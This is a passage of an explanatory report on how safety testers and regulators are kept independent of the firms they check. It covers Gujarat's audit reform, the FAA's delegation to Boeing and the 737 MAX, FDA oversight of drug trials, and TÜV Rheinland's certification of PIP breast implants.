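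Central payment gives whoever controls the payer influence over testers. A ministry that wants to attract industry could set the fee too low for thorough tests, or quietly give strict testers less work. Assigning testers at random by software makes favouritism harder, but somebody still decides which testers are in the draw and whether anyone checks their results. Gujarat's experience suggests that neglect may be as great a danger as corruption, since the board adopted the parts of the reform that software could handle but postponed the back-checks, which needed people in the field. A law that reserves a share of every fee for back-checks would make them harder to drop.

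Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may weaken over a period longer than their two-year study if back-checkers begin to collude with auditors. This was less likely in Gujarat because the colleges had a separate market. In an industry with only a few competent laboratories, this year's back-checker may be next year's tester, so each has a reason to be lenient with the other.

### From pollution audits to product safety

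Some products are easier to back-check than a factory, whose emissions depend on what it is making that day. Two heaters of the same model should behave almost identically, so if a second laboratory buys one in a shop and it overheats, this suggests that either the first laboratory should not have passed it or the manufacturer has changed the product. Back-checks are much less practical when a test takes years or destroys an expensive prototype. For a structure like the dam at Brumadinho, a second engineer can repeat the calculations but may reasonably disagree about how large a safety margin is enough.

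The effect of reform may also be smaller elsewhere. Auditing in Gujarat was exceptionally bad before the reform, with audits selling for less than they cost to carry out, and almost any serious check would have improved it. A laboratory that already runs its tests properly files fewer false reports, so reform has fewer to prevent. Any bias it has is more likely to appear in judgements about borderline cases, where a back-check is less able to expose it.

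On the other hand, the pressure on a product tester can be stronger than on an auditor in Gujarat, because a manufacturer whose product fails an approval test cannot sell it, while a factory in Gujarat that moderately exceeded a limit seldom faced a severe penalty. The design also needs enough testers to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only two laboratories can test a new kind of product, each will be assigned to the same manufacturer repeatedly.

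A licensor could test how far the Gujarat result holds for its own products. OSHA, for example, could do this because its laboratories already test many similar appliances to the same standards. For one type of appliance, it could assign laboratories to a random half of new applications, let manufacturers choose for the rest, and back-check both halves with units bought in shops. It would have to make back-checks equally likely in both halves and tell the laboratories so. Otherwise, it could not separate the effect of assignment from the effect of the laboratories' fear of being caught.

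## Can a manufacturer's own employees act as its licensed testers?

Gujarat's reform made auditors less dependent on the factories they audited. Under delegated certification, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for American aircraft, testers are much more dependent on the manufacturer because they are its own employees.

### How the FAA delegates

Congress first allowed such delegation in the 1920s. Its present form for companies, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), comes from the FAA rule *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), which widened the range of delegated tasks and let more organisations apply.

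A company with an ODA sets up a unit of employees who make findings for the FAA. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. Its unit has more than 1,000 members, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a 2024 report that Congress ordered. Some members inspect parts, while others approve designs or witness tests. Boeing selects them from its staff and pays them. When they act for the FAA, the law treats them as separate from Boeing. Boeing must give them enough authority for this work and keep their other duties from interfering with it.

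The FAA writes the standards, chooses which tasks to delegate and audits the unit. The law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization* explains that the FAA also issues the type certificate, which approves the design, after reviewing the unit's work. With the FAA's permission, the unit may issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

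The FAA delegates mainly because it cannot match the manufacturer's expertise. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers, according to estimates in the travel blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026). Supervising one organisation also takes less work than supervising many individuals. The FAA gave this as its reason in 2025 when it planned to replace some of its individual designees with ODAs, according to the trade association NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025).

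A unit member has only one client, her employer, so N = 1 and the reputation condition from the laboratory example, pN ≥ q, becomes p ≥ q. Suppose she would lose her job if a false finding were discovered, and has a 10% chance of losing it over an honest one. The chance of discovery must then be at least 10% for honesty to be in her interest. In practice, an honest finding is more likely to lose her a promotion than her job, which weakens her incentive to report falsely. But the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues studied in auditors could affect her too, and she may be checking the work of engineers she has known for years.

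### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Boeing had added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the new, larger engines made the aircraft unstable in some critical situations. MCAS could push the nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

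The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this went wrong in two crashes that killed 346 people. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off. The same problem had occurred on that aircraft the day before, but a third pilot in the cockpit had told the crew which switches cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. In March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off.

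#### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. According to the charge, two Boeing technical pilots learned of the extension in 2016 and concealed it from the FAA group that evaluates pilot training. The group then deleted MCAS from its report on the training MAX pilots would need.

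Boeing had a commercial reason to keep pilot training short. It had marketed the MAX as an update that would require little extra training (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). Paul Cassell, a lawyer for victims' families, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. A jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud in 2022, so the evidence against individuals was weaker than the charge against the company might suggest.

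Some of the FAA's ignorance had causes other than deception. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated the certification in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). According to CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021), the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. An agency can therefore misjudge a critical system even when it and the manufacturer follow the established process.

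#### Pressure on Boeing's unit

The FAA's training evaluators did not work for Boeing, so protecting Boeing's unit members from their managers would not have helped the evaluators learn about MCAS. But the House committee also found that some unit members raised important issues with the MAX within Boeing without keeping the FAA adequately informed, even though they were supposed to act on the FAA's behalf.

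By 2015 the FAA was already pursuing 13 investigations of Boeing, and it found that some employees who should have represented the FAA had represented Boeing instead. In a settlement, Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA programme would not advocate for the company. It also paid $12 million, about 0.015% of its gross profits over the period when most of the violations took place.

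The committee cites an FAA survey of its own safety staff. Among respondents in the service that certifies aircraft, 54% thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately, and 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The committee quotes these percentages without the number of respondents, so they are hard to weigh. They also measure FAA staff's opinions, not how often Boeing pressured its unit members.

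The committee blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA, as well as Boeing's technical mistakes and lack of openness. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. Under the Act, the FAA had to require safety management systems (formal procedures for finding and controlling risks) at large aircraft manufacturers and pay closer attention to how pilots respond to an aircraft's systems. The Act also required the expert review of companies' ODAs that led to the 2024 report.

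In 2021 Boeing separated the management of its ODA unit from its design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom unit members could consult about problems at work.

The FAA's expert panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, because managers could still influence unit members' pay and the order in which they would be furloughed (temporarily laid off). A unit member's company supervisor took part in the yearly audit of her work for the FAA. Some engineers in the unit still reported to their old supervisors, although they were supposed to have stopped.

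Some unit members said their managers had treated them differently, or changed their assignments, after they raised concerns about interference. The panel did not count these accounts, so they show that the pressure had not gone away but not how common it was. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well its reforms were working, but Boeing supplied none.

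Pressure could also reach the FAA itself. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing had made agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit member and the FAA team supervising the unit, without consulting either. A firewall inside Boeing cannot prevent such agreements. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the team before deciding a disputed point.

In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. A year later, it proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations and for interfering with safety officials' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

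#### Boeing regains its authority

The FAA took back the job of issuing final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787, which had production defects, in 2022, but it never cancelled Boeing's whole ODA. FAA officials tried to return this work to Boeing in 2023, but the attempt was halted when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the officials had used no objective criteria and, for the 787, had relied on only three inspections.

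The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025. That September it began a trial in which Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that findings on production quality over eight months were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. From 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, while FAA inspectors continued to monitor production.

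This is better evidence than three inspections, but the FAA's announcement gave no figures. If each week's findings came from that week's inspectors, Boeing's inspectors could have been more lenient and still produced similar numbers, because the factory could have prepared its aircraft more carefully for the FAA. They also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own staff. Unannounced back-checks on a random sample of aircraft that Boeing's unit had already passed would be more convincing.

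Even perfect final inspections would not have caught the fault in MCAS, because it was part of the approved design. The 2026 decision does not let Boeing approve new designs, such as the MAX 7 and MAX 10, on its own.

#### The criminal case

In 2021 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing if it paid a settlement and took steps to comply with anti-fraud laws. The Alaska Airlines panel blew out in January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

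In May 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. The new deal required Boeing to pay a further $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. O'Connor dismissed the case in November because he thought the law required him to, though he said that the deal did not secure "the necessary accountability". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused in May 2026 to rehear the families' appeals (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

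### Is delegation worth the risk?

One strong argument for delegation is that the people who designed an aircraft understand it best. An outside engineer might need months to learn what a Boeing engineer already knows, which would delay the aircraft, and she might still miss something. After a battery caught fire on a 787 in 2013, American accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission.

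The inspector general also acknowledged that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record. Delegation has been part of the system for most of that time, so it is compatible with very safe flying, but we can't tell from the record whether flying would have been safer with less of it. Aircraft manufacturers also have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, since crashes are public and investigators usually trace their cause. The MAX crashes grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Delegation that works for aircraft may therefore fail for products whose harm is slow or hard to trace.

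The argument that a manufacturer's employees have the needed expertise also depends on experts staying in their jobs. The panel heard that experienced members were leaving Boeing's unit without being replaced, and that the FAA had a similar problem. In 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA still didn't oversee Boeing's delegated employees thoroughly and was short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). An agency that delegates because it lacks engineers will also find it hard to check the delegated work.

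An obvious compromise is for the agency to delegate routine findings and have its own engineers handle new or dangerous features. This requires the agency to know which features are dangerous, and it usually learns that from the manufacturer. The history of MCAS suggests that engineers who add a function to a safety-critical system should tell the agency directly.

### Laboratories that toy makers own

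American rules for children's products normally require independent tests, but they allow something similar to delegation on a smaller scale. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's page *Lab Accreditation*, the Commission can accept a laboratory that the manufacturer owns, manages or controls if the laboratory is "firewalled".

By law, the Commission can accept a manufacturer's own laboratory only if it finds, by formal order, that using the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as using an independent one. The laboratory must have procedures to protect its results from undue influence, to notify the Commission immediately of any attempt to hide or influence them, and to let staff report such attempts to the Commission in confidence. The CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) also sets out how the Commission can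 suspend or withdraw its acceptance of a laboratory.

Firewalled laboratories were rare at first. When the CPSC recognised four of them in 2010, it had already recognised nearly 250 third-party laboratories. No published study seems to compare how accurately firewalled and independent laboratories test, so the conditions look sensible but are unproven. A direct line like the one to the Commission might have helped the Boeing employees who raised their concerns only within the company, but it does not stop a manager from holding back someone's pay.

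The Commission can also be stricter than the FAA because a toy maker whose laboratory loses its acceptance can send its toys to another. The Commission now accepts more than 600 laboratories worldwide, according to CPSC's *Third Party Testing*. Boeing's unit has no such substitute, so when the FAA took back the job of issuing final certificates for the 737 MAX, its own inspectors had to issue them all for almost six years.

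## How are drug trials kept honest when the drug company runs them?

American drug law separates producing evidence from judging it. A company designs, pays for and runs the trials of its own drug, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency with its own reviewers, decides whether to approve it. By contrast, when Boeing's engineers act for the FAA, they judge evidence that their own colleagues produced.

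### Who does what

A company that wants to test a new drug writes a protocol, a plan setting out which patients will take part, what the comparison group will take instead and which results will count. Many companies then hire a contract research organisation (CRO), a private firm that runs trials or analyses blood samples for a fee. The FDA sees the protocol before the trial starts and can stop a trial it considers too dangerous.

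An ethics board must approve the protocol before any patient enrols. It checks that the risks are reasonable and that patients will know about them. Large trials often also have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm. Both bodies exist mainly to protect the patients in the trial, and neither decides whether the drug may go on sale. The company usually pays for both, and some ethics boards are businesses that compete for its custom, so they have a client-pays problem too.

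After the trials, the company sends its results to the FDA, whose doctors and statisticians analyse them again and decide.

A CRO resembles a private testing laboratory in that the manufacturer chooses and pays it. But a laboratory that certifies heaters, or a notified body that certifies medical devices in Europe, decides whether the product passes, whereas a CRO only supplies evidence. A lenient CRO is therefore less useful to its client, which still has to persuade the FDA. A company that wants to sell in the United States also cannot apply to a more lenient agency instead, so in the honesty condition, q (the chance that an honest failure loses the client) is close to zero for the FDA.

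Public review is expensive. Reviewing human drugs cost the FDA $1.76 billion in fiscal year 2025 and took the equivalent of 5,153 full-time employees, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The agency counted the equivalent of about 119 full applications, or nearly $15 million each, although the money also pays for overseeing early trials and reviewing changes to drugs already on sale.

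### What each safeguard prevents

The FDA can hardly check a trial by repeating it when the trial took four years and 3,000 patients, so most of its safeguards are meant to make the original trial hard to manipulate.

**Registration and fixed endpoints** stop a company from choosing its measure of success after seeing the results. An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures, such as survival after a year. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its maker measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To prevent this, the trial's protocol must name the main endpoint in advance. US law also requires companies to enter most drug trials, except the earliest, in a public register, so that outsiders can notice when a trial goes unreported or its endpoint changes.

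**Randomisation** assigns drugs by chance, so doctors cannot give the new one to the patients most likely to recover. **Blinding** keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is taking which drug, so their hopes cannot bias their reports of pain or mood. Neither helps if the company has chosen a weak comparison. A trial that compares a new painkiller with too small a dose of an old one can be perfectly randomised and blinded and still mislead anyone who doesn't look closely at the dose.

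**Patient-level data** let the FDA see what happened to each patient. If the company's analysis left out twelve people who dropped out with side effects, the agency's statisticians can add them back and rerun it. They are much less likely to catch data that someone carefully invented from the start.

FDA staff inspect some of the hospitals and laboratories involved in trials, comparing the submitted data with the original records. Penalties have to deter fraud at the sites they don't visit. Knowingly submitting false data is a crime, and the FDA can also bar a doctor from running trials of new drugs or refuse to accept a laboratory's work.

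### Swapped blood samples at Semler

Semler, a CRO in Bangalore, India, ran bioequivalence studies, which companies need before they can sell generic copies of drugs. Typically, volunteers take the original drug and the copy at different times, and the laboratory measures how much of each enters their blood. If the levels match closely enough, the maker of the copy does not have to prove again that the drug works. A dishonest laboratory could fake a match by swapping blood samples, much as technicians in Mexico City tested a clean car under a dirty car's registration.

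FDA inspectors visited Semler in September and October 2015. According to a later FDA letter, they found documents on Semler's server indicating that someone had substituted samples, and possibly manipulated or diluted them, in studies that supported drug applications. The inspectors' report, FDA (2015), says that Semler had kept no audit trails (automatic logs of what was done on an instrument) for archived projects on three instruments from January to late May that year. Semler acknowledged that a spreadsheet on its server recorded the substitutions, but said it could not determine who had created the spreadsheet or whether the results were affected.

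In April 2016 the FDA told drug companies that Semler's studies were unacceptable and that the companies would have to repeat them (FDA, 2016). It also changed the ratings of generics it had already approved on Semler's data, to show that there was not enough evidence to substitute them for the original drugs, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. The FDA had found no reports from patients or doctors that raised serious safety concerns about these drugs.

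Semler sued. The Pink Sheet's *The Case Of The Suspect Spreadsheet* reported that the company accused the FDA of having "annihilated" its business based on a "suspect spreadsheet" by a "rogue employee", and denied ever submitting false data to the agency. The FDA had told Semler's clients that the company's practices had resulted in the submission of invalid data.

The FDA could punish Semler without revoking a licence, because companies seeking American approval have little reason to hire a CRO whose data the agency rejects. Semler's clients also had to pay for new studies, although the FDA's notice accused only Semler of misconduct. That gives drug companies a reason to check a CRO before hiring it. But the inspection came too late to keep the affected generics off the market, and it depended on a file that a more careful offender would have deleted.

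In a similar case eight years later, European regulators reviewed more than 400 medicines tested by Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, India, after an inspection there produced critical findings (*CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*). In March 2024, a committee of the European Medicines Agency confirmed its advice to suspend or refuse authorisation for some generics (European Medicines Agency, *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*, 2024).

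### The bias that remains

Most sponsors can get a flattering result without swapping samples. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, updated in 2017 by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021). In the table, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that industry-sponsored studies had the feature 1.27 times as often as other studies.

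| Feature of the study | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

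If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate quality and the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low quality. We can conclude almost nothing from the result on harms because its confidence interval is so wide.

Company studies were no worse than others at randomising patients or following them up, and were more often properly blinded, so poor technique does not explain the gap. The reviewers concluded that the bias comes from factors that standard quality checks do not cover. They suggested that these include how the company frames the question, designs and analyses the study, and words the conclusion (Medical Xpress, 2017).

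Part of the gap also has an innocent explanation. Companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs that did well in early tests, while universities may be more willing to run trials with uncertain outcomes. A larger share of company trials would then succeed even if everyone acted honestly. But this cannot explain why the conclusions of company papers matched their own results less often.

More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are not a representative sample, since successful trials are probably cited more. The figures on openness are more informative. The full protocol was available for 359 of the trials, but only five simply made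 their data available to others.

Most of this evidence concerns what companies publish, which can differ greatly from what they send to the FDA. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) examined 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the agency. Judging by the medical journals, 94% of the trials had succeeded, but by the FDA's own analysis only 51% had. The agency knew about the failures because companies had to report them, while many doctors relied on the journals and did not know. So a public reviewer with full access to the data can detect much of the sponsorship bias, though that bias may still mislead doctors.

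### Does the FDA lean towards the companies?

All this relies on the FDA's judgement. Critics argue that the agency depends on the drug industry for money, works to the industry's deadlines and loses staff to better-paid jobs there.

#### User fees

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees towards the review of their products. In fiscal year 2025, fees covered 77% of the cost. Fees make up about half of the FDA's total budget for 2026 ($3.64 billion of $7.07 billion), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). That share has been growing. Between 2021 and 2026, yearly fee revenue rose by almost $900 million and tax funding by about $140 million.

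A company pays the FDA $4.68 million to submit an application with clinical data, according to the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026*. The fee is due on submission, so the agency gets the same amount whether or not it approves the drug. The money goes into a common pool and does not pay for the review of that particular drug. The consultant Steven Grossman said in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the fee does not buy approval.

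The FDA's fees give it very little incentive to approve any particular drug. Application fees are meant to bring in only a fifth of the revenue. The rest comes from annual fees on approved drugs, $442,213 per product in 2026, which the FDA cannot collect on a drug it has rejected. But a legal formula sets the total that the agency aims to collect each year, and the agency then sets the fee per product to reach it, so approving one more drug mostly divides the same total among more products.

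No single company can dismiss its reviewer, but the industry has more influence as a group because it helps set the terms on which reviewers work. The law that lets the FDA charge companies fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates the fees and its performance goals with the companies it regulates (Holland & Knight, *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization*, 2026). If Congress does not renew the law by the end of September 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees, according to the biotechnology trade association BIO (2026).

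Drug companies mainly bargain for speed. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the agency initially turns down too many applications it later approves. It also credits the fees with cutting review times from an average of more than 29 months in 1992 to a median of 12 months for ordinary drugs and eight for urgent ones. The Chamber represents business, and other things also changed over those decades, but more reviewers can certainly read more applications. Faster review benefits patients waiting for a good drug as much as it benefits the drug's maker.

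The law is also meant to keep the fees from replacing tax funding. In 2025 the FDA had to spend at least $288 million of tax money on drug review, and it spent $399 million.

#### Deadlines

In return for the fees, the FDA promised to decide on most applications within a set time. By 2008, its goal was to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. These goals are not legally binding, but missing them would weaken the agency's position in the next negotiation.

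In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. One possible explanation is that deadlines lead to hasty decisions. A reviewer who still has doubts three weeks before the deadline may decide they are not serious enough to justify missing it.

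FDA staff disputed the finding in the same journal, saying that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and stood by their main result. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern. Few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the estimate a lot.

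Differences in difficulty may explain part of the pattern, if reviewers leave hard cases until last and those cases cause more trouble whatever the deadline. They probably don't explain all of it, because drugs that ran past the deadline were presumably at least as hard and should then have done at least as badly. The deadline itself seems to have some effect, though the size is uncertain. This would be a different problem from capture, since a rushed reviewer need not favour the company. If the agency had to reject any drug it still had doubts about at the deadline, it would wrongly reject good drugs instead of wrongly approving bad ones.

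#### Jobs in industry

FDA reviewers know a lot that drug companies will pay for. Bien and Prasad (2016), in the medical journal *BMJ*, traced the careers of FDA doctors who had reviewed cancer drugs and found that more than half of those who left the agency went on to work or consult for the industry. Only about two dozen had left, too few to give a precise share. The study also did not test whether those who left had been lenient, and a company may prefer to hire a strict reviewer who can predict the FDA's objections.

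People also move from industry to the regulator. In July 2025 the FDA put George Tidmarsh, who had founded and led several drug companies, in charge of its drug centre, according to The Independent's *FDA names former pharmaceutical company executive to oversee US drug program*. He resigned that autumn after the agency placed him on leave during an inspector general's investigation. A drug company had sued him over alleged conflicts of interest, which he denied, HealthDay's *Dr. Richard Pazdur Appointed to Lead FDA's Drug Division After Turbulent Year* (2025) reported. The company complained that he had treated it unfairly, which suggests that officials from industry may have rivals there as well as friends.

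#### The approval of aducanumab

Critics most often cite the case of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by the American company Biogen. In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. When it analysed further data, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, while the other did not. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted almost unanimously against treating the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked.

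The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It relied on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about. Aducanumab cleared the brain of amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen, including on the briefing document for the advisers. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

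Fixed endpoints did not help here because the regulator based its approval on a different measure from the trials' main one. No safeguard aimed at the company could have prevented that. The agency's defenders can reply that patients had few alternatives, that the law permits approval on surrogate endpoints, and that two later drugs that clear amyloid modestly slowed decline in their own trials. The agency's close contact with Biogen is consistent with both capture and sincere belief in the drug. Moore and colleagues' experiments with auditors suggest that the two can be hard to tell apart, even for the officials themselves.

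### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The agency's recent troubles have come more from the government than from the drug companies. It lost some 3,500 employees in early 2025, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. At least ten people led its two main review centres between the start of 2025 and May 2026. Of the two directors in office at the 2024 election, one had served for nine years and the other for almost four.

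It is hard to tell how much reviewing capacity the FDA has lost. HealthDay reported in November 2025 that the drug centre was down by about 1,000 people, to 5,000. Yet the agency's accounts show that staff time spent on drug review rose by 3% in fiscal year 2025. Those accounts include months before the cuts and count paid leave as time worked, so they may understate the loss. They also show that the office responsible for inspections cut its time on drug review from 169 full-time equivalents to 139. With fewer inspectors, the FDA would be less likely to find another spreadsheet like Semler's.

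Under Marty Makary, who led the FDA until May 2026, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and biological drugs, the agency announced new policies in journal editorials and on social media without first publishing drafts for comment. Several biotechnology companies reported that the agency had gone back on earlier guidance. Companies need that guidance to last because they may design a four-year trial around it. Some employees accused Prasad, who co-wrote the study of reviewers' careers, of retaliating against staff who challenged his decisions. Reviewers who fear their director have as much reason to keep quiet as those who fear a client.

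Makary resigned after months of complaints from health industry executives, anti-abortion activists and tobacco companies, according to Boston 25 News' *FDA fills four senior roles*. In September the government appointed permanent heads for both review centres, one of them a longtime drug company executive. President Trump withdrew his nominee for commissioner, and at the end of November Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named Sara Brenner the next acting commissioner, Hindustan Times' *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA commissioner* reported.

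The FDA and the industry have negotiated terms for fees from late 2027 to 2032, and the agency must send them to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes two of the proposals. One would let the FDA extend a deadline once while it considers a company's response to faults found in a factory inspection, and another would have an outside body assess how the agency handles first reviews. The extension would relieve some of the pressure that Carpenter and his co-authors described, but only where the doubts concern manufacturing. The outside assessment is meant to reduce avoidable refusals and missed deadlines, so the assessor would have less reason to look for drugs that the FDA approved too soon.

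## What does a tester lose when it passes an unsafe product?

A tester that passes an unsafe product may lose its licence, owe damages to the victims, or face a supervisor that inspects its work and publishes the faults. Each of these raises L, the term in the honesty condition for the amount a tester loses if someone discovers a false pass. The case of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with unapproved silicone, gives an idea of how large L is in practice. PIP's tester was TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV SÜD, which appears in the Brumadinho case.

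### How PIP hid its gel

PIP chose TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, as EU law allowed. In October 1997 TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants, and later renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design of PIP's silicone implants. The design specified a gel from the American supplier Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a different gel, made from industrial silicone that cost about a seventh as much as the medical kind, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*.

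The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, describes how PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they learned that an audit was coming. The company also deleted its purchases of that gel from its computerised records, but it did not falsify the records of what it bought from Nusil. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 implants that should have contained Nusil gel, so an auditor could have exposed the fraud by comparing gel purchases with implant production.

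TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). It never had the implants themselves examined in that time. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, counts 13 checks over a slightly longer period, none of which found a breach of the rules. The fraud ended in March 2010, when the French medicines regulator inspected the factory. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants. An estimated 400,000 people were victims, mostly in Latin America.

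TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland with extensive false documentation, and that TÜV Rheinland's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. The French criminal courts found that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of PIP's fraud, and the civil courts later found that it had also been negligent. These findings are compatible, because a careless tester is easier to deceive, and neither is a finding of capture.

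### What a tester owes a patient who never hired it

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP used the wrong silicone.

A German appeal court rejected her claim. It reasoned that TÜV Rheinland's contract was with PIP, and that extending the contract's protection to patients would make the tester's liability unlimited. It also thought that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough as long as nobody suspected anything.

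Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the EU directive on medical devices. The EU court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But it must act with due diligence, and if there is evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all necessary steps to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that the purpose of a notified body's work is to protect the people who end up with the device.

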